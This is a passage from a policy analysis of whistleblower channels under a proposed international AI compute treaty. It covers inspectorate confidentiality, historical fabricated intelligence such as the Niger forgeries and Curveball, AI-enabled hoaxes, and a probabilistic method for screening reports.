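If the account is right, Iraq was hiding weapons programmes and was also correct that its enemies were spying through the inspectors. Under an AI treaty, the engineer's government could similarly be hiding the hall and still have a legitimate complaint about how the treaty body handled her report.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that more than 30 governments gave the UN teams intelligence in the 1990s, but apparently only a handful ran covert collection. That was enough to seriously damage UNSCOM. Iraq had shut out the inspectors after the December 1998 bombing, Russia was calling for UNSCOM's abolition, and the Security Council replaced it at the end of 1999 with a new body, UNMOVIC.

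### Should information flow only one way?

In March 1999 a panel of experts proposed rules to prevent a repeat. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) said the inspectorate's relationship with intelligence agencies should be "one-way only". Governments would supply tips, and inspectors would talk to them only to clarify information or refine an assessment. The panel also wanted the UN to employ most inspectors itself and borrow fewer from governments. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, agreed that the relationship should be one-way. Powell (2004) reported in *Seeking the Truth* that Blix told an audience in California that intelligence agencies offering tips had to understand that they would get nothing in return.

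The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear proliferation, called it shortsighted to ban inspectors from giving any feedback to governments that send them tips. With feedback, a government can learn which of its sources are reliable, send better tips, and prosecute companies that broke export rules. The institute distinguished this controlled exchange from using inspectors for missions outside their mandate.

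Both arguments have some merit, and an AI treaty could address much of each. If a government's tip led inspectors to the engineer's hall, the inspectors could tell that government whether they had found undeclared chips and how many. The government would learn whether its source was reliable without receiving the engineer's report, her name or a plan of the building.

### Everything goes to Washington and Beijing

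Article X(4) of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the treaty body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and reports. The treaty body "does not filter or withhold" anything from them. Both countries would use the material in verification efforts built on their own intelligence services, which would therefore not need to penetrate the treaty body to get it.

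The drafters want each power to be able to check the evidence for itself. Unfiltered access also guards against officials burying a report out of caution or under government pressure. Without it, China might suspect Western staff of discarding evidence against the United States, and the United States might suspect Chinese staff of discarding evidence against China.

The rule still conflicts with the draft's promise in Article X(2) to protect reporters' identities. Article X does not specify which rule prevails if a report contains a name. A lawyer could argue that the narrower rule on identities overrides the general one, so staff must remove names before forwarding reports. The drafters should state this explicitly, because the text also supports the opposite reading.

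Removing a whistleblower's name from her report might not be enough to protect her. Suppose reports go to the American and Chinese governments, and an engineer from one of those countries reports chips that violate the agreement. Forty people can enter the hall where the chips are kept, twelve of them worked there in the week she describes, and only three of those could have read the labels on the racks. Her government could narrow its search to those three people. It would also learn of the accusation in time to move the chips. If she came from any other country, the American and Chinese governments would read her report, but her own government might not.

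Other members would have reason to withhold information. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the "third party rule" from intelligence sharing, under which a recipient may not pass on shared information without the originator's permission. Article X(4) has no such exception. A government that gave the treaty body a secret satellite image would be giving it to both the United States and China, which many governments would not do.

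### How the nuclear and chemical inspectorates keep secrets

Scher and colleagues cite the confidentiality clause in the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, which requires "every precaution" to protect secrets the Agency learns. The clause bars the Agency from sharing what it learns with any state, except that specific information may go to its Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, and to staff who need it for their duties. Even then, the Agency may share only as much as its work requires. Some secrets therefore reach governments, though no member is entitled to the whole file.

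The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar limits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces it, may request only the information it needs, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers. The convention still entitles members to routine data, such as each other's declarations, so they can judge compliance. A separate commission settles disputes about breaches of confidentiality.

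Rules on staff do not stop outsiders from breaking in. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They had diplomatic passports and a hired car with equipment in the boot for breaking into the building's wireless network. The Organisation was then working on the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England and on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Netherlands expelled the four men and revealed the operation that October. Russia called the trip routine.

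The GRU case shows that an accused government would have the most reason to attack a reporting office. A rival would want the secrets in the reports, but the accused government would want the names of the people who sent them. Being identified is the greater danger for the engineer, so a channel that let her stay anonymous from the start would protect her better than any promise to keep her name secret.

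### Iran's accusations against the nuclear inspectorate

Iran has accused the Atomic Energy Agency of serving its enemies since June 2025. Its complaints mix several charges that need different evidence.

The most serious accusation against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is that it passes on secrets. In early November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was giving sensitive information to Iran's adversaries. Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, reported his remarks in *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries* but gave no example of what Grossi had passed on. Iran had tried to document the charge in June 2025 by publishing papers it said it had stolen from Israel. One was an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting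 countries. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, which reprinted an Israeli newspaper's account, found no concrete evidence in the papers. Grossi said the stolen material probably concerned an Israeli research centre that the Agency also oversees. The JNS article is partisan, but the papers it describes would not show a leak even on a reading that favoured Iran.

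Iran's mission in Vienna made a narrower complaint. It said Grossi had breached the safeguards agreement by revealing the locations of nuclear material and facilities in press interviews, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi’s remarks as violation of safeguards deal*. Anyone can check this charge by comparing the interviews with the agreement's confidentiality clause. The answer would depend on how much he added to the IAEA's published reports, which had named Iran's main sites for years.

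Iran's most frequent charge is that the Agency's reports help lead to war, which does not involve a leak. On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, told Grossi that he had made the Agency a partner in the war, according to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. President Trump had said that week that the United States could strike Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that inspectors had been unable to enter, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). Baqaei described the Agency as a link in a chain that led from technical reports to war.

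Even an inspectorate that kept every secret could face this last accusation, because its job is to announce breaches. The engineer's treaty body would be more exposed to it than the Agency, since the draft lets members bomb a site as a last resort. Better confidentiality would address Iran's first two complaints, if they were true, but only limits on the use of force would address the third.

### Could espionage support an inspection request?

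The negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty argued over where evidence for an on-site inspection could come from. The United States wanted to use its own intelligence as well as data from the treaty's network of monitoring stations. China and several developing countries objected that this would favour the states with the best satellites and could legitimise spying.

The compromise allows an inspection request to rest on data from the monitoring network, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. States must have obtained that technical information consistently with general principles of international law. An inspection needs 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. When China signed, it declared that it firmly opposed any use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty in the name of verification.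 The treaty has never come into force, so nobody has tested the wording.

A whistleblower's account comes from a person, so it does not fit the test-ban treaty's wording, although it might tell a government where to point its satellites. The AI draft, like the test-ban treaty, requires national technical means to be consistent with international law, but it allows inspections based on any credible information, including a whistleblower's account. China would therefore have to accept inspections based on reports from insiders, after refusing in 1996 to accept inspections based on reports from spies. It might agree because its seat on the Executive Council would let it block any inspection on its territory. A working inspection system would probably require removing that veto, which would reopen the 1996 dispute.

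Negotiators could limit the use of a reporting channel for intelligence gathering by letting inspection requests rely on insiders' unsolicited reports, but not on information that a state had directed an insider to collect. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a government could present its agent as a volunteer, but it would at least give China a text that did not endorse recruiting its citizens.

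### Recruiters who pose as the channel

Foreign intelligence services already recruit under false names online. Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI counterintelligence official, described the method in a video that a law firm summarised on Mondaq. Officers or their proxies set up consulting companies and AI-generated personas and offer Americans paid work. They first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper, and later for classified or proprietary information. AI has made the companies look credible and removed the language errors that used to give them away.

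The technique in the FBI's warning could easily be used against whistleblowers, though the warning did not mention them. A rival could copy the treaty body's website or set up a charity that offers whistleblowers legal advice. It might ask the engineer for her job title, then for the layout of her workplace, and by the time she suspected anything it would have enough to blackmail her. Anonymous channels make this worse because she cannot see who is reading her messages.

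Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could visit a building that the verifying side physically secures, which would protect against both impostors and a state that blocks or alters messages. Every employee might have to visit, to hide which ones had something to report. The paper considers this impractical for the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which each have around 100,000 staff. People who are not closely watched could use anonymous internet tools, but the false website would then be a problem again.

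A national government can also call its own information gathering a whistleblower scheme. In spring 2026 the US House select committee on China published an email address for reports of research partnerships with entities tied to China's defence or industrial base, according to Xinhua's *China denounces U.S. move to sabotage bilateral normal sci-tech exchanges, cooperation* (2026). The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that the committee also asked for reports of undisclosed foreign funding and conflicts of interest.

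Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 10 April that the United States was stretching the idea of national security and disrupting normal exchanges, but Beijing did not accuse the committee of spying. *U.S. 'Whistleblower' Scheme Hurts Tech Ties with China* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objected that the committee treated joint papers with sanctioned Chinese institutions as suspect, although American export rules exempt research meant for publication. It also complained that nobody would verify the reports. As a warning, it cited the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme of 2018 to 2022, in which only about a quarter of defendants had been convicted by the end of 2021.

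The newspaper's concern for due process is selective, since China's Ministry of State Security runs its own hotline for reports of suspected spies. Its point about lawful conduct is stronger, because a treaty whistleblower reports a breach of her country's treaty commitments, whereas a professor who co-wrote a published paper may have broken no rule. The AI draft would connect members' domestic channels to the treaty body's system without limiting those channels to reports of treaty breaches. A committee like the one in Washington could therefore become an official route for sending reports to the treaty body, and China would have reason to regard everything sent that way as American intelligence gathering.

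### Shorter reports, neutral staff and a ban on tasking

A standard form could be limited to the place, the type of breach, the rough quantity and how the reporter knows. The engineer would give the hall's coordinates and say that it holds about 4,000 undeclared H100-equivalents and that she saw the racks at work. For banned research, she could name the team and the rule it broke, and inspectors could examine the method on site instead of receiving a copy.

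Short reports are harder to check and easier to invent, since anyone could fill in the form in a few minutes. The form still includes the location, which may be the fact a military most wants to hide.

Neutral staff would make the treaty body harder for one power to exploit. The body could employ its own intake officers, choose them from countries with no stake in a case, and bar them from sending raw reports to any government. Staff lent by governments cost an international body little and bring expertise from national laboratories, so members would have to pay more to replace them and might get less experienced people. UNSCOM borrowed its camera technicians from the US government because it lacked the skills it needed.

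The United States and China would also have to give up the unfiltered access that Article X(4) promises them. Sending both countries a cryptographic hash of each report on the day it arrived could reassure them. If they later obtained the report, for instance after an inspection, they could confirm that nobody had altered it. Numbering the reports would also let them spot, from gaps in the list, any that staff had dropped. Scher and colleagues do not propose this, and it would not help if officials failed to act on what they read.

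A ban on tasking would let intake officers ask what a reporter already knows but never ask her to look for more. They could tell her this at the start and record the interview. If her government later charged her with working under foreign direction, the recording would be evidence in her favour. But it would identify her if someone stole it, so staff might keep only a written list of the questions. The treaty body would lose some cases because of the ban. If the engineer never noticed the serial numbers, nobody could ask her to read them, and inspectors would have to collect that evidence themselves or go without.

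### One bit per person

Harack and colleagues describe the most restrictive design as a theoretical ideal. A state would designate a group of people who are certain to know whether it is complying. Each would regularly travel alone to a secure building in neutral territory and answer a single yes-or-no question. The system would pool many answers before reporting the result to both sides.

If the channel accepts no text or photographs, a reporter cannot reveal a design by accident, and staff have nobody to question further. A thief who broke into the system after the reports are pooled would find only a number. A rival would have trouble imitating a building to which the accused state sends its own people.

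The drawback is that honest mistakes become hard to separate from real reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people take part and each has a 1 per cent chance of answering yes by error or out of spite. Even if the state is complying, there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one yes. The treaty body would need a threshold, such as acting only on six or more yes answers. It would then raise a false alarm in about 1.6 per cent of rounds. If it held a round every month, it would have at least one false alarm in about one year in six.

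Now suppose the state is cheating and 30 of the 200 know. If each of them has a one-in-five chance of saying so, six or more people will answer yes about 80 per cent of the time. If fear cuts each person's chance to one in twenty, this falls to about 10 per cent. The scheme therefore depends heavily on whether people believe the pooling protects them.

A pooled yes also doesn't show inspectors where to look. If the group worked at twelve sites, inspectors might have to visit all of them, and the AI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. Pooling the answers site by site would narrow the search, but a small pool gives its members less cover. A state that learned that six of 40 staff had answered yes could interrogate all 40.

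Harack and colleagues list other ways a state could defeat the scheme. It could hide the work from the designated group, choose only loyal people for it, or threaten their families in private. It could also let them believe that it would punish everyone if the count came back positive. Controls on a state's computer systems might prove that particular people had seen particular information, which would make hiding the work harder. Intimidation is harder to rule out, because a government has many ways to influence its own staff and cannot prove that it has used none of them.

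They assume that whistleblower systems will not work for militaries or secret government projects, though such systems may help in open settings such as academic research. The engineer's government would have no reason to put anyone who worked in the hall on the list, so she would have to contact the treaty body herself in a written report, which outsiders could steal, forward or misuse.

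## How false accusations are fabricated and planted

A treaty body that accepts written reports will also receive false ones. A planted accusation is a false report that a state or its agents create or feed into a channel on purpose, but private liars send false reports too, and an honest person may pass on someone else's lie. In the case of the engineer and her hall, a deception could take five forms:

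- Invented evidence: there is no hall, and someone has made up the documents, the photographs or the engineer herself.
- Genuine evidence with a false story: the hall exists, but its machines mine cryptocurrency and the sender knows it.
- An honest reporter whom someone has fed lies: the engineer believes in the hall because a rival's agent slipped her a forged inventory.
- A fake report from the accused state: her government sends the treaty body an accusation that will collapse on inspection, so that inspectors distrust the next one.
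- Disinformation about a genuine witness: the hall is real, she has seen it, and her government spreads lies about her.

All five involve someone who knows the truth and hides it, unlike an honest mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, some American analysts were wrong about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, but they believed what they wrote. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed, and the tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. According to the presidential Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story, so they came to treat evidence against their theory as support for it. Investigators concluded after the war that the tubes were for rockets, as Iraq had said.

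### Forged papers from Niger

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome forged papers about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. A foreign intelligence service had already sent the CIA three reports on the supposed deal, one of which gave the "verbatim text" of a contract for 500 tons. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the papers that month. CIA analysts did not get copies for several months, and in the meantime they kept citing the deal to policymakers. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to Britain, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. A British inquiry later found that Britain's claim did not rest on the forged papers.

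The International Atomic Energy Agency received the papers in February 2003 and compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. On 7 March, 13 days before the invasion of Iraq began, its director general told the Security Council that they were not authentic (*The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). The forger had misspelled words, got officials' titles wrong and cited an outdated law. One paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after the statement, did not dispute the finding and noted that American officials had voiced doubts when they handed the papers over.

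The forgery was more believable because an Iraqi official really had visited Niger in February 1999, and earlier intelligence about plans for that trip seemed to confirm the contract. Nobody has publicly established who forged the papers or why, so it is uncertain whether a state planted them.

### Curveball's invented career

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories and that he had worked on the project. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred reports from him. It did not try to check who he was, because it saw itself as a "conduit". The Germans would not let American officers question him.

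CIA weapons analysts believed him because his account was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they expected of Iraq. US intelligence agencies, which had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, now judged that it had them, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile factories to the Security Council. The official estimate also cited other sources, but two of them had provided only one report each. A third had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts kept using it.

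A CIA memorandum of December 2002 also gave as a reason to trust Curveball that American contractors had replicated his design and that "it works". According to *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006), the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg investigated this claim and concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Even a working replica would have proved only that someone could build such a factory.

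As early as 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trucks supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball's office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began there. The supposed designers of the factories did not know him. He said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve people, but travel records showed that he was out of Iraq at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew all his reports.

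The CIA suspected that the Iraqi defector known as Curveball had lied to gain permanent asylum. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. Investigators found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress or any other organisation had directed him, so his reports were knowingly false but probably not planted. An AI treaty that offers asylum to whistleblowers, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, would help an engineer with a true report escape, but it would also reward a fabricator acting without a government's backing.

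### Witnesses played by actors

A Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 invents both whistleblowers and their evidence. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, documented 77 of its operations up to 5 March 2025. They used deepfakes and videos, sometimes with amateur actors. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) dates the first to 2023. At least 20 aimed to influence national elections, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation.

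A typical operation begins when a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist posts a video on a newly created channel, according to *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, The Ukrainian Week's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg cited Ukrainian intelligence for its claim that a GRU unit paid for the servers and AI tools. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so that claim needs independent support.

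One video appeared on X in October 2024, shortly before the American election. A man used the name of a former pupil at the school where Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, had taught, and falsely accused Walz of sexual abuse. Millions of people saw it. The Washington Post then found the real former pupil, who said he was not the man in the video. US intelligence officials attributed the video to Russia, and independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516.

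The operation continued after VIGINUM's count. During Moldova's 2025 election, fake journalists and real pro-Russian influencers both spread its stories, according to Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*. A treaty body could probably expose an actor posing as a whistleblower quickly by checking where she worked, unless she reported anonymously. But a public video might create pressure for an inspection before anyone had identified the speaker.

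### Real places with false captions

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington in August 2002 that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. International inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and found an enrichment plant under construction. Several journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave the group its information, while the group credits its own network inside Iran. If the journalists are right, a rival state used the group to publicize a true accusation.

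In February 2015, during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, the NCRI claimed that Iran had another secret enrichment plant, beneath a compound in Tehran. It showed a photograph of a heavy door that it said would block radiation. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, reported in Foreign Policy that the picture came from the website of an Iranian company that sells safes and secure doors. The compound belonged to a firm that made identity documents and so had good reason to install thick doors.

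The photograph and the compound were genuine, but the story about them was false. Outsiders cannot tell whether the group invented the story or believed someone else who had. The group had been right about Natanz in 2002, which helped it win attention for the later claim about a basement in Tehran but was not evidence that the claim was true.

Physical evidence can mislead in the same way. American forces found two suspicious trailers in Iraq in spring 2003. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said that some parts resembled those in the mobile factories he had described. The CIA announced that the trailers were probably for making biological weapons, but investigators later concluded that they made hydrogen. An accuser could attach a false story to an ordinary data centre, and inspectors who found thousands of computers there might take them as proof.

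### A commission that trusted its hosts

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague and cholera. China repeated the charge at once and soon claimed that 448 American aircraft had spread germs over its north-east in less than a week. For a month that spring, a quarter of Soviet media coverage was about the allegations, and millions of people around the world marched in protest. China and North Korea refused offers from the World Health Organization and the Red Cross to investigate.

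They instead hosted a commission of ten scientists led by Joseph Needham, an eminent British scientist with Marxist sympathies. Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, reports that the commission did no field investigation and accepted the evidence its hosts presented. Needham acknowledged this in interviews. The commission's only bacteriologist, Nikolay Zhukov-Verezhnikov, was also a general in Soviet state security. The other members seem to have been mostly sincere, and their 669-page report gave the charges scientific authority by upholding them.

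The best evidence that the Korean War germ warfare accusations against the United States were fabricated comes from the accusing side. In May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership told Mao that it had been misled and that the accusations "were fictitious". Telegrams from the same weeks describe Soviet personnel helping to fabricate evidence. The documents came out of a power struggle in Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who started the inquiry, wanted to damage a rival. But they fit a memoir by Wu Zhili, who had run the Chinese army's health division in Korea. He called the affair "a false alarm" in the memoir, which a Chinese journal published in 2013, after his death. China and North Korea still maintain the accusations.

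According to Wu, the affair began with a real observation in January 1952, when Chinese troops reported about eighty insects, ticks and fleas in the snow near their trenches. His laboratory found no dangerous bacteria on them, and he found nobody who had fallen suspiciously ill. His commander, Peng Dehuai, called him an American agent when he reported this. Wu kept his job and helped to prepare what the foreign visitors saw. Within weeks, what may have been an honest mistake had become a state fabrication. Wu was the person best placed to stop it, and he had faced the accusation that the engineer's government would probably make against her.

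### When the accused writes the accusation

There is no public case of a state sending an arms inspectorate a false report about itself. This is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because a successful attempt would look like any other report that turned out to be wrong.

In a close parallel from journalism, a woman told the Washington Post in November 2017 that Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, had made her pregnant when she was a teenager. The newspaper had recently published other women's accusations against him. Its staff found a fund-raising page that appeared to be hers and mentioned a new job in conservative media. Reporters then saw her enter the offices of Project Veritas, an activist group known for undercover stings on journalists. The Post never ran her accusation and instead published an account of the attempted deception. If it had run the accusation,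 Moore's supporters could have exposed it as false and cast doubt on the other women. No evidence showed that Moore took part.

A government could do the same to a treaty body, using a site it fully controlled. It might anonymously report 4,000 chips in a warehouse that was actually empty, then welcome the inspectors and invite the press. The inspection would use up one of the 20 the draft allows per country each year, and officials might hesitate to act when the engineer's true report arrived.

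Mixing false material with true has a similar effect. Two days before the French presidential vote in 2017, Russian military intelligence leaked real and phony emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, as Casey Newton recalled in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. Macron's digital director said his staff had fed the hackers false documents to waste their time. A state that expected a leak from its laboratories could plant crude fakes in its files and point to them when the real documents came out.

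### Lies about a genuine witness

Guan Heng, from Henan in central China, secretly filmed suspected detention camps in Xinjiang in 2020 and published the video in October 2021. By December 2025 he was seeking asylum in the United States. On 13 December, two days before his hearing, the owner of an X account called "Sunset Pirate" posted that Guan had filmed army training bases. The owner described himself as a journalist who had reported on the military in Xinjiang.

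He supported this with a short clip from Guan's nearly twenty-minute video. In the full video, Guan says that one facility might be military and that the suspected camps are behind it. The clip left that out, according to Human Rights in China, an advocacy group that publicised Guan's case. Known defenders of Beijing spread the posts, as did a few accounts that usually presented themselves as critics of the Communist Party. Other accounts alleged that Guan had made the film to get asylum by fraud.

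On 18 December a military commentator released a recording from 2024 in which the account's owner apparently offered him €40,000 a month to work for China's overseas propaganda. The owner deleted the account within hours, and a blogger then identified him as Jin Liang, a former reporter for the Chinese army's newspaper. On 19 December the US immigration authorities withdrew their motion to deport Guan to Uganda.

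Human Rights in China treats this as proof of an organised state campaign, but its evidence does not prove one. The recording suggests that Jin recruited propagandists, but it predates the attack on Guan and contains no order to attack him. Deleting an account after such an exposure does not prove that Guan's footage is authentic either. The comparison between the clip and the full video is much stronger evidence, because anyone can repeat it.

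The organisation also suggests that someone who criticises the Party but defends it on Xinjiang may be a hidden collaborator. But plenty of honest people hold mixed views. The engineer's government could apply the same reasoning to her. If she had publicly criticised its rivals but reported its data hall, it could call the criticism her cover.

### What generative AI changes

On 2 January 2026 a supposed software engineer wrote on Reddit that a food-delivery company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered worse pay to those who scored high. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X. Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the author for proof. The author sent a photograph of an Uber Eats staff badge and, the next morning, an 18-page confidential paper full of charts and formulas.

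The paper fooled Newton at first. Then he noticed that it supported every accusation in the post, even those unrelated to the paper's subject. The accuser could not name a colleague who might explain it. Newton asked Google's Gemini about the badge, and it detected a hidden watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. When Newton asked for the accuser's name, the accuser said goodbye and deleted the messaging account. A former ride-sharing engineer told Newton that companies do not set out sinister plans in technical papers like this one.

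Pringle (2026) reported in Fortune that Uber Eats and DoorDash denied the claims and that DoorDash's chief executive said he would fire anyone who thought such a practice acceptable. According to Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*, The Verge, a technology site, reported that the post was probably AI-generated but left up an earlier item asking readers which company it was about. The Defense Intelligence Agency had made a similar but more serious mistake when it left a fabricator's report in circulation.

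Newton would once have found the paper credible largely because it would have taken so long to make. AI can produce such a paper in minutes, so the apparent effort is no longer good evidence that it is real. A forger could probably also avoid many of the errors that exposed the Niger papers by asking a chatbot to check the spelling, the officials' titles and the day of the week. The watermark exposed this forger only because the forger used a tool that adds one.

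The number of false reports may be a bigger problem than how convincing they are. As an invented example, if a treaty body needed two working days to dismiss each false report, a rival that sent 500 in a year would occupy more than four investigators full time and delay the review of true reports. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that Russian operations already use bogus leads to distract journalists.

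AI also makes it easier to deny genuine evidence. If the engineer photographed the racks, her government could say that AI had generated the picture. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Most foreign information manipulation still relies on older methods. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) recorded 540 incidents in 2025, and 27 per cent of those it analysed involved AI-generated or manipulated material, according to UNITED24 Media's summary of the EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026). The service could not attribute 65 per cent of the incidents to any country. A treaty body might likewise establish that a report was false without learning who sent it.

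### What is cheap and costly to fake about an AI project

Most of what an insider can send through a reporting channel is now easy to fabricate. The physical signs of a large project are still expensive to create, and a rival cannot easily create them on another country's territory. The table uses the example of the engineer's hall of 4,000 H100-equivalents. Its assessments are inferences from the cases above and the hardware's published specifications.

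| Evidence | What it would take to fake | What it leaves open even if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and chat messages | Minutes with an image editor or AI tool | Who wrote them, and whether they were jokes or plans |
| Training logs | A script, or a log copied from a real run elsewhere | Where the run took place |
| Memos, badges and inventories | Minutes to hours, and a sample of the real format | Whether anyone carried out the plan |
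| Photographs or video of racks | Little, with AI or footage of another site | The location, and whether the state has declared the chips |
| The chips themselves | About $125 million at 2025 prices | What they are computing |
| Power draw | About 5 megawatts of continuous supply | Whether AI chips or other machines use it |
| Cooling | Equipment that removes roughly the same amount of heat | The same question, since a cryptocurrency mine also gives off heat |
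| Several independent staff | People with real jobs at the site whose accounts agree under separate questioning | Whether all of them relied on one misleading document |

The power figure is based on a hall of 500 servers with eight H100 chips each, which Nvidia rates at up to 10.2 kilowatts per server. A rival could not install that load in a foreign building to support a false report, but it could choose a building that already used that much power and make up a story about it.

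Additional witnesses provide much less evidence if their accounts share an origin. Analysts thought that three other people had confirmed Curveball's story, but none of them proved reliable. Testimony from three engineers who had each counted the server racks would be far harder to fake than testimony from three who had read the same inventory.

Reports of banned research would be the easiest to invent, because the evidence would consist mostly of memos, code and logs. Such research may need only ordinary computers, so testimony from independent staff would be the only evidence left in the table that is hard to fake. A team of five might not include a second person willing to talk.

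## Checking a report before anyone acts on it

The Atomic Energy Agency exposed the Niger papers by comparing them with genuine letters, a cheap check that came months after American officials had begun to cite the uranium deal. A treaty body should make its cheap checks first and keep the expensive ones, above all inspections, for the reports that survive. No treaty sets out a full procedure for screening reports from individuals. But the rules that states have written for accusing one another, together with the mistakes over Iraq, suggest asking four questions in this order:

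- Does the claim concern a breach of the treaty, and is it specific enough to check?
- Could this person know what she claims to know?
- Does independent evidence agree with her?
- Is there enough to justify an inspection?

### The claim and the person making it

A state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention must identify the country, the size and type of the site, and the rule it thinks the country has broken. It must also describe the suspected breach and give the information behind its concern. An individual will seldom know which rule applies, but the treaty body's staff can work that out. The engineer's report of about 4,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in a particular building is specific enough. Staff can look up the building in the register of declared chips within minutes, and if the hall and its chips are listed, she was mistaken and the matter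 ends there. An anonymous message that her government is secretly building superintelligence might be true, but nobody could check it until someone named a place or a team.

Staff would then ask how she knows. Investigators learned only after the invasion of Iraq that Curveball's office had dismissed him in the year his secret project supposedly began. The treaty body could ask the engineer for her job, her dates of employment and her reason for being in the hall, and compare her answers with records she did not supply, such as a staff directory or a conference programme. It could not call the site, because her managers would then learn that someone had talked.

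If the accuser is anonymous, staff could ask her to describe something outsiders cannot see, such as a marking on the inside of the loading door. Her answer helps show whether she had been inside, but only after inspectors check it against the door. These questions will not catch a spy who has a real job at a real site, because they only test whether the accusation has a plausible origin.

### What one confirmation is worth

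Corroboration means confirming a report with evidence from a different source. How much it adds depends on how often the same check would also confirm a false report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treaty body receives 100 reports of hidden data halls, of which ten are true, and checks each against satellite images or electricity records. The check confirms 80 per cent of the true reports, which is eight, and 5 per cent of the 90 false ones, which is 4.5 on average. A confirmed report is therefore 64 per cent likely to be true (8 out of 12.5).

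The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the check, the odds that a report is true are 1 to 9. The check is 16 times as likely to confirm a true report as a false one, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by 16, which makes them 16 to 9. A second confirmation, from an independent check of the same quality, multiplies them by 16 again. The odds are then 256 to 9, a probability of 97 per cent.

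A careful fabricator would choose a building that already looks right, such as a cryptocurrency mine with a similar power draw. If half of the false reports pass the check for this reason, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a report is true by only 1.6, which raises its probability from 10 per cent to 15 per cent.

| Situation | True reports that pass | False reports that pass | Chance that a report which passes is true |
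|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One check | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Two independent checks | 6.4 | 0.2 | 97% |
| One check, look-alike buildings | 8 | 45 | 15% |
| One check that confirms only 40% of true reports | 4 | 4.5 | 47% |
| One check, with 990 false reports instead of 90 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

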